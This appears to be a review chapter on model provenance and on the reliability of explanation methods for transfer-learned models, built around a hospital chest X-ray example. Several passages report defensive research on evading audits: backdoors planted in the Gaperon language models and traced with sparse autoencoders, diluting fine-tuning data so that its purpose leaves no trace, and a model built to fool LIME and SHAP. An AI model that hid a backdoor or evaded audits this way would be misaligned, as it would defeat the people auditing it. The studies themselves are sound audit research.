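Both methods identify the dataset by a hash, which doesn't describe its contents. A hospital could be certain that a supplier had trained on the dataset with a particular hash and still not know whether it included data from any children. To find out, someone the hospital trusts would have to examine the data and confirm that they match the hash.

| Technique | What a positive result establishes | What the supplier must reveal | What remains a matter of trust |
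|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing | The named signer issued exactly these files | Its identity | The signer's honesty, the safety of its keys, and what the weights do |
| Signed bill of materials | The named signer made this statement | Datasets, base models and software | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Comparing weights | The two models probably share starting weights | The weights of both models | Which model came first, and whether its maker had permission |
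| Comparing answers | The models agree more than unrelated ones do | Access to both models, and for Stemma the source's probabilities | Whether the controls were suitable, and whether shared data explains the result |
| Order of training data | The suspect probably depends on a particular training run | The source's data, or part of them, in order | That the source's supplier shuffled its data and reported the true order |
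| Data marks | The supplier probably trained on the marked data | The model's output probabilities | Everything about data that nobody marked |
| Proof-of-learning and transcript checks | The training record is consistent with the final weights | Data, settings and checkpoints, at least to an auditor | That the supplier did not forge the record or leave out a little data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The stated procedure and the hashed data produced these weights | The procedure and the hashes | What the data contain |
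| Protected chips | The hashed program and data produced these weights | The program and the hashes | The chip maker, the chip's defences, and what the data contain |

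## What can explanation methods show about a model built by transfer learning?

Even with proof of a model's origin, a user may not know why the model gives the answers it does. Several explanation methods work without the base model's training data. They can show which parts of an input affected an answer and what fine-tuning changed. However, tracing an inherited fault to the training examples that caused it requires those examples, which most suppliers do not release.

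Suppose a hospital downloads a general image model, trained on photographs that the supplier has not disclosed, and fine-tunes it on its own chest X-rays, labelled "pneumonia" or "healthy". Some of the X-rays have a printed stamp in one corner. The model does well in tests, but the staff suspect that it labels stamped images "pneumonia" too often. They could try to explain four different things.

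| What the hospital wants to explain | Methods | Is the base model's training data necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Why starting from this base helped or hurt | Comparing many transfers, comparing two networks, removing source classes | Yes, for most of the analysis |
| Why one X-ray got a certain answer | Heat maps, concept bottlenecks, prototypes | No |
| What fine-tuning changed inside the model | Comparing activations, testing internal features | No, but a before-and-after comparison needs the base's weights |
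| Which training examples shaped an answer | Influence estimates, text matching | Yes, unless the examples are the hospital's own |

### Why a transfer helped or hurt

A user can compare a model trained from the base with one trained from scratch to see whether the transfer helped, but explaining the difference is harder. In *Knowledge-based Transfer Learning Explanation*, Chen, Lécué and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations that people without machine learning expertise could follow. They used networks that predict whether American flights will leave late.

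They divided the flights into 92 domains, each covering one airline on one route. They described each domain in an ontology, a formal set of facts and rules from which software can derive further facts, and added facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Then they transferred a network from every domain to every other, which makes 92 × 91 = 8,372 transfers. Let *a* be the performance of a network trained only on the target domain, *h* that of a transferred network with only its last layers retrained, and *s* that of a transferred network with every layer retrained. Their measure of transferability simplifies to

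(*h* + *s*) / 2 − *a*

The last step was to look for facts that correlated with this number. Transfers tended to go worse when many facts were true of only one of the two domains, and they tended to go badly between two small airlines. Combinations of facts correlated more strongly. For example, the combination of both airlines being large listed companies and both routes ending in California had a correlation of 0.35.

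A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation, and it doesn't show that the size of the airline or the destination caused that variation. The search covered a huge number of combinations, and 4.8% of those with four facts passed a significance test that about 5% would pass by chance if no combination mattered. The researchers also required a minimum correlation strength, but some of the remaining explanations may still be coincidences.

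The hospital has made only one transfer, so it has nothing to correlate. A company that had adapted models for dozens of hospitals could use the method, and might find that transfers work better between hospitals with the same make of scanner. The company would need a factual description of the source and target data for each transfer.

*A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive tool for examining a single transfer. The tool displays the accuracy of the original and fine-tuned networks on each class, and plots images from both datasets, placing those the fine-tuned network treats as similar close together. It then selects the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and searches for pairs, one from each network, that respond similarly to the target images. From these pairs, an analyst can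 see which parts of the original network the fine-tuned one still relies on.

Another part of the tool measures how differently each neuron behaves in the two domains. It trains a linear classifier to tell source images from target images by the neurons' contributions, much like the separating classifier of Ben-David and colleagues. A neuron with a large weight in this classifier helps to distinguish the domains, while one with a weight near zero may carry knowledge that they share. (It may also just duplicate another neuron.)

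The hospital could do the neuron matching, because that requires only the two networks and its own X-rays. It would need some of the supplier's photographs to measure how well the neurons separate the domains. It couldn't score the original network on its X-rays, because that network has no "pneumonia" label.

### Removing part of the source data

In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested what causes a transfer to succeed by changing the ImageNet source data and repeating the training. This gives more direct evidence than correlations and plots, which don't establish cause.

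Removing one class at a time would reveal little, because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog and the others would make up for a missing one. The researchers therefore removed random groups of classes. They trained 7,540 models on different subsets and fine-tuned each one on the target task. For every source class *C* and target image *t*, they computed

influence of *C* on *t* = (average probability of the right answer with *C*) − (average probability without *C*)

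If the models trained on photographs of bookshops give the right answer an average probability of 0.71, and the models trained without them give it 0.74, the influence of bookshops is −0.03, so including those photographs makes the prediction worse.

With CIFAR-10 as the target, the most helpful classes were mostly obvious, such as tailed frogs for the class "frog". The harmful classes included bookshops and jigsaw puzzles. Removing the most harmful classes raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6% when the extractor was kept frozen during fine-tuning. On a dataset of pets, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.6%, but on flowers it didn't improve. These are the best results from trying different numbers of removed classes, so they may slightly overstate the benefit.

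The method can also explain individual mistakes. The model often labelled one picture of a dog "horse", and the source class "sorrel horse" had a strong negative influence on its predictions for that picture. Removing the class made the model label the dog correctly more often. The researchers also adapted the method to single source photographs. The most harmful ones were often mislabelled or odd, such as a flying lawnmower that made the model worse at recognising an aeroplane of similar shape. The most helpful ones were often copies of images in the target's test set, so the test scores partly measured memorisation.

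The hospital would most like to have this kind of evidence, which might show that a feature the base learned from photographs with printed logos now responds to stamps, or that some of the hospital's test images were in the source data. But Jain and colleagues needed the whole source dataset and thousands of training runs. A hospital that starts from a model trained on ImageNet can at least get the data. One that uses a base whose training data is hidden would have to ask the supplier to run the experiment, and might have to hand over X-rays.

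### Why the model gave one answer

The hospital needs only the finished model and the X-ray to explain a single answer. The most common explanation is a post-hoc heat map, which a separate method produces after training by colouring the parts of the image that mattered to the answer.

Grad-CAM makes heat maps from the network's own gradients. A late layer of an image network produces a stack of small maps, each of which marks where the network found a certain pattern. Let *F*ₖ be one of these maps, and let *α*ₖ be the average amount by which the score for "pneumonia" would rise if the values in *F*ₖ rose slightly. The heat at each point is

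max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*F*ₖ)

This takes one run forwards through the network and one backwards.

SHAP instead hides parts of the image and records how the answer changes. Suppose the model gives the X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. With both the lungs and the stamp covered, the probability is 10%. With only the lungs visible it is 45%, and with only the stamp visible it is 30%. Revealing the lungs adds 35 points if the stamp is still covered and 60 if it isn't, which averages 47.5. Revealing the stamp adds 20 points if the lungs are still covered and 45 if they aren't, which averages 32.5. The two averages add up to the 80-point difference between covering both parts and showing both.

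Two regions give only four combinations to try, but an image cut into 49 patches gives about 560 trillion. SHAP therefore estimates the averages from a sample of combinations, typically with hundreds of runs per image.

In this example the stamp accounts for 32.5 of the 80 points, which confirms the staff's suspicion about this X-ray. The heat map doesn't show how the model came to rely on stamps. The hospital can look for the cause in its own data by comparing the shares of stamped and unstamped X-rays that show pneumonia. If the shares are equal, the base model becomes a likelier source, but the hospital can't search the supplier's photographs for the ones that caused the problem.

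Two other methods build the explanation into the model. A concept bottleneck makes the network predict things a doctor would recognise before it gives a diagnosis. The hospital keeps the pretrained extractor and trains small classifiers on top of it for concepts such as "cloudy area in the lower lung" or "fluid around the lung". A final layer sees only the concept scores *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and computes

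score for pneumonia = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*

A radiologist can see which concepts led to the answer, correct one that is wrong, and watch the score change. This requires doctors to label the concepts on the hospital's X-rays. The concept classifiers still use the inherited features, so a stamp on an X-ray could raise the score for "cloudy area". The explanation would give a medical reason for an answer that had little to do with the lungs.

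During training, a prototype network stores the features of some typical patches from the hospital's own X-rays as prototypes. For a new image, it finds the patches closest to each prototype and adds up the similarities, so a doctor can see both the suspicious area and the older case it resembles. The pretrained extractor determines what counts as similar, so if it learned to group images by grain or contrast, the model may match two patches that look quite different to a radiologist.

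### Moving explanation ability between models

Training a model to explain itself usually requires example explanations for the new task. In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do without these examples by adding the difference between two other models' weights to the model's own.

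The classifier builds on CLIP, a public model from OpenAI that matches images with text. CLIP cuts an image into 49 patches and produces one list of numbers for the whole image and one for each patch. The classifier compares the whole image's list with the text of each class name. Comparing each patch's list with the same text gives the patch a score, and the scores form a heat map. Ordinary CLIP models produce poor heat maps this way because they were not trained to match patches with text.

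The researchers therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet twice, once for classification alone and once for both classification and imitating SHAP's heat maps. Let *S* be the weights of the first model and *S*\* those of the second. The difference *S*\* − *S* should contain mainly the ability to explain. Given a model with weights *T* that someone has fine-tuned from the same CLIP for another task, the new weights are

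*T* + 0.7(*S*\* − *S*)

The new model needs no further training and produces an answer and a heat map in a single run. Preparing the difference took about 100 hours of GPU time, but its maker has to do this only once. The person who adds it doesn't need ImageNet or CLIP's original training data.

The team tried this on ten datasets, including cars, road signs and satellite images. Average accuracy hardly changed, going from 89.0% to 88.6%. They compared the ten patches each model marked most important with the ten SHAP picked. The paper's overlap scores convert to roughly four matches out of ten, up from one or two before the addition. Random picks would match about two, and training on explanations for the target task itself gave about five. SHAP is a noisy standard, though, since a second run on the same model matched only three or four of the first run's picks.

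They also covered patches in order of importance and recorded how the model's own answer changed. The new heat maps did at least as well as SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and better than random maps in all 40. This is better evidence that the marked patches affect the answer.

In a further test, the researchers repeated the training with the SHAP maps shuffled, so that each map belonged to the wrong image. The resulting difference still produced 96% of the improvement in how the model ranked the patches, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the single most important one. Much of the method's benefit therefore comes from a general tendency that doesn't depend on having the right explanation for each image. Yoshikawa and colleagues warn that the method "may produce lower-quality or misleading explanations" on a new task, and that plausible heat maps can make people trust a model more than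 they should.

That warning matters to the hospital because none of the ten datasets was medical. If its X-ray model was built from the same CLIP, the hospital could add the difference in minutes and get tidy heat maps, but it would have to repeat the covering test on its own X-rays before trusting them. The patches would also be large, each nearly 6 centimetres across on an X-ray 40 centimetres wide. The method changes the weights, so the hospital would also have to retest the diagnoses. For a certified model that nobody may alter, the researchers recommend an external method such as SHAP.

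### What fine-tuning changed inside the model

A heat map covers one image at a time. To learn what fine-tuning did to the model as a whole, one can compare its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, with those of the base model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with language models. They ran 10,000 random texts through both versions of a model and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each of the five positions they averaged

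*δ* = (activation in the fine-tuned model) − (activation in the base)

They then inserted *δ* into another prompt and checked which words the model gave a high probability. They also added a multiple of *δ* to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. One of the models had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the subliminal learning described earlier. With the first method, its likely words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the random texts had nothing to do with cats. With the second, when the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

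The team gave this material to an AI agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also test both versions of the model with five prompts. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. It identified most of the details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

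All of this requires the base model's weights, but not the training data of either model. It works because the models had overfitted to a narrow subject, which left traces of that subject whatever text they processed. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent did little better than guess the topic. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. A supplier could therefore add ordinary text to the data to hide the purpose of its fine-tuning.

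The subtraction can also miss the hospital's problem. If the base model already responded to printed stamps and fine-tuning didn't change that response, it appears in both activations and cancels out. A difference that involves stamps would point to the hospital's own X-rays as the source, but the model might still respond to stamps even if no such difference is found.

A user may also find a feature in the model that responds to something suspicious and want to remove it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a feature controls the associated behaviour. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose makers had planted harmless backdoors. One three-word trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

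They broke up the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Most of the *h* values are zero for any given text, and each direction *d* is a feature that ideally stands for one thing. The team looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random text. They then tested whether setting a feature's *h* to zero stopped the model from switching languages, and whether adding its *d* on clean prompts made the model switch.

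Some features in the model's attention layers detected the French trigger perfectly, but in one such case, removing the selected features had no effect, and adding one made the model write French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, had far more effect on the output. In a model with 8 billion weights, removing a set of these features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time. With German, removing features could completely stop the model from switching languages, but adding them almost never caused the switch. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen little German.

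A user who finds a perfect detector and deletes it may therefore leave the backdoor working. Likewise, a neuron in the hospital's model that responds to stamps may not affect the diagnoses. The hospital would have to switch it off and check whether they change. The researchers in the study also needed to know the triggers so they could compare prompts with and without them. They trained the autoencoders mostly on text from the models' training mixture. An outsider would have to use other text, and the autoencoders might not learn the same features from it.

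### Which training examples shaped an answer

Repeating the training without one example would show exactly what that example did, but nobody can afford this for millions of examples. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the error on an X-ray *x*, and let *g*(*z*) be the same for a training example *z*. If there are *n* training examples, removing *z* changes the error on *x* by roughly

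*g*(*x*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*) / *n*

The matrix *H* describes how the gradients change as the weights move. A positive result means *z* helped. For a network with 25 million weights, *H* has 625 trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has converged and that removing one example would move the weights only slightly, which is not quite true of large networks.

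Researchers can check such estimates by training a model on new facts and testing whether a method finds their source. *TRAK* (2023) uses a test in which a language model is trained further on a set of abstracts. The test includes only questions that the model answers correctly after this training but not before, and scores a method by whether it finds the abstracts that state the same fact. But an abstract that states a fact isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from.

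The hospital can compute influence for its own X-rays, and it might find a few stamped images that someone had mislabelled. It can't compute *g*(*z*) for a photograph it doesn't have. The results are easy to misread, because some of the hospital's own X-rays will always rank highest, even if the real cause is in the supplier's data.

For text, a simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ai2's language models, whose training data are public. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, the system cuts the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks for the longest passage that also occurs in the training data. It then adjusts the passages so that they don't end mid-word, and drops any that lie inside a longer match.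 In an answer about the singer Celine Dion, one match was "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

The search is fast because the system uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a passage is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. If each step halves the range, searching four trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

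A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document or would have answered differently without it. The system can also miss a source after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. It did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages of more than 15, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke up the match.

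The hospital's model produces only a diagnosis, so there is no text to match. The hospital could search the supplier's photographs for near copies of its X-rays or for pictures with similar stamps, but only if the supplier published the photographs.

### Carrying a person's understanding to a second model

The hospital's staff may already know another model, perhaps one that estimates the risk of heart disease, and assume that the new one works the same way. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) study how to help people in this position. They approximate each model by a simple sum in which every factor has a weight, and explain the second model through its differences from the first. If *u* is the list of weights for the first model, the weights for the second are

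*v* = *Au* + *b*

where *A* and *b* rescale, combine or shift the old weights. For example, body mass index might count equally towards heart disease and diabetes, while chest pain counts for much less in diabetes. Someone who knows the first set of weights then has to learn only the change for chest pain. The method keeps the number of such changes small.

The researchers tested this with people who had to understand two related models. One pair of models covered the risks of heart disease and diabetes, and another covered two sizes of particle in polluted air. Some participants got explanations of only one model, and others got separate explanations of both. Those who were instead shown the differences between the models were best at predicting the second model's decisions, remembering its factors and describing how the models were related. They also needed more mental effort, which could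 be a problem on a busy ward.

The hospital can use this method without either model's training data if it can run both models on suitable cases. But the method explains the simplified sums, which are easier to write for a list of measurements than for an X-ray. If the sums have no term for the stamp, the staff could understand the explanation perfectly and still not know that the stamp affects the diagnosis.

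## Are these explanations reliable enough for medicine and other sensitive uses?

So far, the evidence doesn't show that heat maps help doctors notice when a model's diagnosis depends on the wrong part of the image, which is usually why a hospital puts one beside each diagnosis. Heat maps can help a developer check a specific suspicion, such as that the model relies on a printed stamp, but they are poor evidence that a particular diagnosis is right.

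*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a heat map is only a measurement. An explanation makes a claim about what the model does, such as "this score depends on the lower left lung", and somebody must be able to show that the claim is false. There are four things to check:

| What an explanation should do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Change when the model changes | Replace the trained weights with random numbers and compare the explanations |
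| Point to what the model used | Cover or edit the marked area and see whether the answer changes |
| Reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspected | Train a model to rely on a planted feature, then show its explanations to people who don't know about it |
| Improve the user's decisions | Compare decisions with and without the explanation, including cases in which the model is wrong |

### Maps that barely depend on the model

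In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The resulting network recognises nothing, so its heat maps should change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backprop, which also traces gradients back to the image but drops negative values on the way, gave almost the same map however many layers they randomised.

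Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of the image when networks had been trained on shuffled labels and had only memorised random answers. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and needs no training. On an X-ray, such a map could trace the ribs and heart convincingly.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. A hospital should therefore run the check on its own model and X-rays.

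### Do heat maps show what the model used?

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hottest point fell inside the correct area 29.4% less often, on average, than the point chosen by a separate group of radiologists. The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes (an AUC of 0.969), but Grad-CAM's hottest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM outlined two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, better than the radiologists in the comparison group.

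These scores measure whether the heat map marks the disease, which may not be what the model used. If a model relies on a stamp in the image, an accurate map will mark the stamp and score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the heat map causes a low score.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested which parts of an X-ray influenced the answers of MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, which answers written questions about images. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, covered one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared these drops with a heat map of the model's attention. If the map showed what the model used, the two would have a strong positive correlation. The correlation was −0.10 for the base model, and −0.05 and −0.17 for two versions fine-tuned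 with LoRA on 500 examples. On another dataset, all three correlations were close to zero, at about +0.06 or slightly lower.

Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases. Its answers hardly depended on the X-ray, so a heat map over the X-ray can't explain them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the localisation tests that the other models failed. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because one classifier put 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best version of MedGemma. The covering test is stronger evidence of a difference, although covering part of an X-ray with a grey square produces an image unlike any real X-ray.

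Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used an image editor instead of grey squares to remove the disease from the area that experts had marked. They kept only cases in which this edit changed the model's answer and an edit to the rest of the image did not. That left 3,940 cases across six open models, with good evidence of which area mattered in each.

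None of 11 existing methods found these areas reliably. The researchers scored each method by the overlap between its box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. The best existing method averaged 39% on the ImaGenome dataset, but its boxes included 99.9% of the correct area, so it probably marked almost the whole image. The team's own method, MedFocus, covers one named part of the body at a time and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. It scored 54% on ImaGenome, though it takes its list of body parts from that dataset, which may have helped. On VinDr-CXR, where the marked areas are smaller, it scored 15%, barely above the 14% for covering small patches.

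### A spurious feature that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A network trained on these images learned to associate the tag with that age group. The heat maps highlighted the tag when it was present, but on X-rays without one they gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. They also often highlighted the tag for a normal network that didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses it. When the spurious feature was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even if the tester knew about it.

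The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for models that relied on a spurious feature:

| What participants saw | Not warned about spurious features | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
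| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people a little more doubtful, but no group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning. Some of the doubt wasn't specific to faulty models, because seeing influential examples also lowered the rating of a normal model from 4 to 3. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rejected the faulty models, and a concept method can score "hospital tag" only if somebody has thought of it as a concept.

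*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help to detect unknown spurious features. But the useful information may be too subtle for people to see, in which case software would have to find it.

### Can a heat map warn a doctor about a mistake?

A recent study closely matches the example of a hospital that adapts a general image model to X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used X-rays from an American hospital to fine-tune two networks pretrained on ImageNet. They tested both networks at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, so a good warning of errors would have been very useful.

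For each heat map, the researchers computed

*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, *E* is 1.5. A low value might mean that the model relied on something outside the body. But in one of the networks, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect findings.

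A simple confidence score worked better than *E*. It was based on how far the model's output was above the threshold for reporting a finding. In Hanoi, 56.6% of that network's reported findings were wrong. The error rate was 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% in the half with the highest *E*, or about 244 versus 292 errors per 580 findings. Adding *E* to a confidence-based detector set up at the original hospital never improved its AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made one detector worse.

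There is a mathematical reason not to treat Grad-CAM as a second opinion. In this type of network, if *z* is the score for a disease, *b* a fixed number and *N* the number of positions on the map, then before Grad-CAM removes the negative values,

sum of the map = *N*(*z* − *b*)

The map therefore spreads the same score over the image. The evidence for the model's answer is usually inside the chest, whether the model is right or confidently wrong. These heat maps had passed the random-weights test, so passing it doesn't make a map useful for catching errors.

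Chapagai and colleagues did not test doctors, but they cite a 2023 randomised study in which Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed heat maps, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but the gap between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

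Other studies have found mixed results. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians accepted half of the false AI diagnoses, and heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. Each physician saw only one false AI diagnosis per explanation type, so that ranking is uncertain. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of specific image features than with comparisons to typical cases. It also cites Gaube and colleagues, who found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit.

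Two reviews suggest that the quality of AI advice matters more consistently than the explanation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but it also found cases in which very reassuring explanations made people rely too much on a model.

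### How much does a general image model add?

A hospital could avoid some inherited faults by training its own network, but it might lose some accuracy. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights. On about 200,000 photographs of the retina, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 96.4% to 96.7%. A network less than a twentieth of that size reached 95.8% with or without pretraining. On chest X-rays, pretraining improved results for some diseases and slightly worsened them for others.

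Pretraining helped more with only 5,000 retinal photographs, raising ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%. It raised a smaller network only from 93.6% to 93.9%, which means much of the benefit came from making an oversized network usable.

Later studies found more benefit from pretraining. Ke and colleagues reported a significant gain from ImageNet pretraining on chest X-rays, according to *HistoTransfer* (2021). *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) revisited the question with much larger models. *Transfer Learning for Retinal Vascular Disease Detection* (2022) describes experiments with up to 300 million pretraining images and networks of up to 380 million weights, in which the gains depended on larger models and datasets. Raghu and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to today's large models.

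Suppliers now also pretrain models on medical images. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 tissue-sample models on images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by medical centre than by biology. This grouping doesn't prove that a diagnosis built on such a model depends on the centre, but in controlled experiments, errors were more common when such technical cues were easier to access.

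Raghu and colleagues also found that large pretrained networks and large networks trained from scratch had similar accuracy but processed the images differently internally. A hospital that changes its base model should therefore retest its explanations, even if accuracy stays the same.

### A heart monitor with heat maps

Like many papers, *Designing ECG Monitoring Healthcare System with Federated Transfer Learning and Explainable AI* offers explanations as a feature of a medical system. Raza, Tran and colleagues (2021) sort heartbeats into five classes. They first train a network to remove noise from ECG recordings, then move its first three layers into the classifier and freeze them. They trained the first network themselves, so the transfer learning involves no third-party supplier. The design lets hospitals train the classifier together without sharing patients' recordings.

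The system uses Grad-CAM to colour the parts of each heartbeat that influenced the answer. Raza and colleagues show some examples in which the coloured parts include waves that cardiologists consider important. Those waves make up much of a heartbeat, so even a poor map might mark some of them. Raza and colleagues did not run any of the four tests.

Two of the tests would have been easy to run. The system takes about 2.3 seconds to produce an answer and a heat map, so rerunning it on 100 heartbeats with random weights would take under four minutes. The researchers could also have flattened the part of each recording that the heat map highlighted and checked whether the predicted class changed. They sensibly advise clinicians to check the heat maps against their own knowledge, but a map gives little help to a doctor who must already know which part of the recording matters.

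The paper's accuracy figures, 98.9% on clean recordings and 94.5% on noisy ones, may also be too optimistic. The data come from 47 people, and the paper describes splitting the data at random but doesn't mention keeping each person's heartbeats together. If the same person's heartbeats were in both the training and test data, accuracy on new patients could be much lower.

Some recent papers are more careful. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also uses heat maps, but warns that an area can stand out on a map without having caused the model's answer.

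### A loan model that hides discrimination

A lender may have a motive to make its explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed how it could do this. LIME and SHAP both test a model on many altered versions of an applicant's details. Many of these versions don't resemble real people. One might combine a student's age with forty years of employment.

Slack and colleagues built a model that recognises such altered records. It judges real applicants by gender alone but switches to a harmless feature, such as the size of the repayments relative to income, when a record has been altered. Because the explanation method tests the model mostly on altered records, it reports the harmless feature as the reason for the decision. The researchers tested this deception on several datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants, and it worked better against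 LIME than against SHAP. A bank that gave customers these explanations could appear to meet a legal duty to explain its refusals while concealing the real reason.

An auditor could probably catch this model by changing only the gender in real applications and submitting both versions. The changed records would still look realistic, so the discriminatory rule would apply to them. Comparing approval rates for similar men and women would also help, and neither check requires an explanation from the lender.

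### Should people rely on explanations at all?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user usually doesn't know which. In a 2018 competition that the credit-scoring company FICO ran on home-loan data, Rudin's team entered an interpretable model about as accurate as the black boxes.

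Some evidence from medicine also supports this. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray model that scores each patch of the image separately and combines the scores, so its map shows exactly how much each patch contributed. Its AUC on ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network. Across all 14 findings in the dataset, however, it detected 76.3% of cases, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary network. A neural network still scores each patch, so a doctor can see which patch mattered but not what the network responded to inside it. Rudin's advice is therefore easier to follow for a model that assesses loan applications, in which every entry has a clear meaning, than for one built on somebody else's image features.

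In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept that explanations can describe how a system generally behaves, but argue that they can't assure a doctor that one patient's result is right. They recommend thorough validation instead. The results of Chapagai and colleagues support them. Local validation would also have revealed a serious fault in one of the networks in that study, which detected 42.4% of cases of fluid build-up in the lungs at the original hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford, because its reporting threshold didn't suit the new images.

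Validation covers only the conditions in the test data. If nearly every pneumonia X-ray in the test set has a stamp, a model that relies on the stamp will score well. The hospital has to suspect this before it can test the model on images without the stamp, and a heat map may prompt that suspicion.

People who defend using explanations for debugging and audit can point to real discoveries. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a method that sorts the heat maps of many images into groups, so that an analyst can notice an odd group instead of judging one map at a time. It also mentions networks that identified cancer from the staining patterns of particular laboratories. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) comes from researchers who had earlier found that Alzheimer's models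 for brain scans relied on signs of sex and race that people can't see, by comparing the disease model's maps with maps for those attributes.

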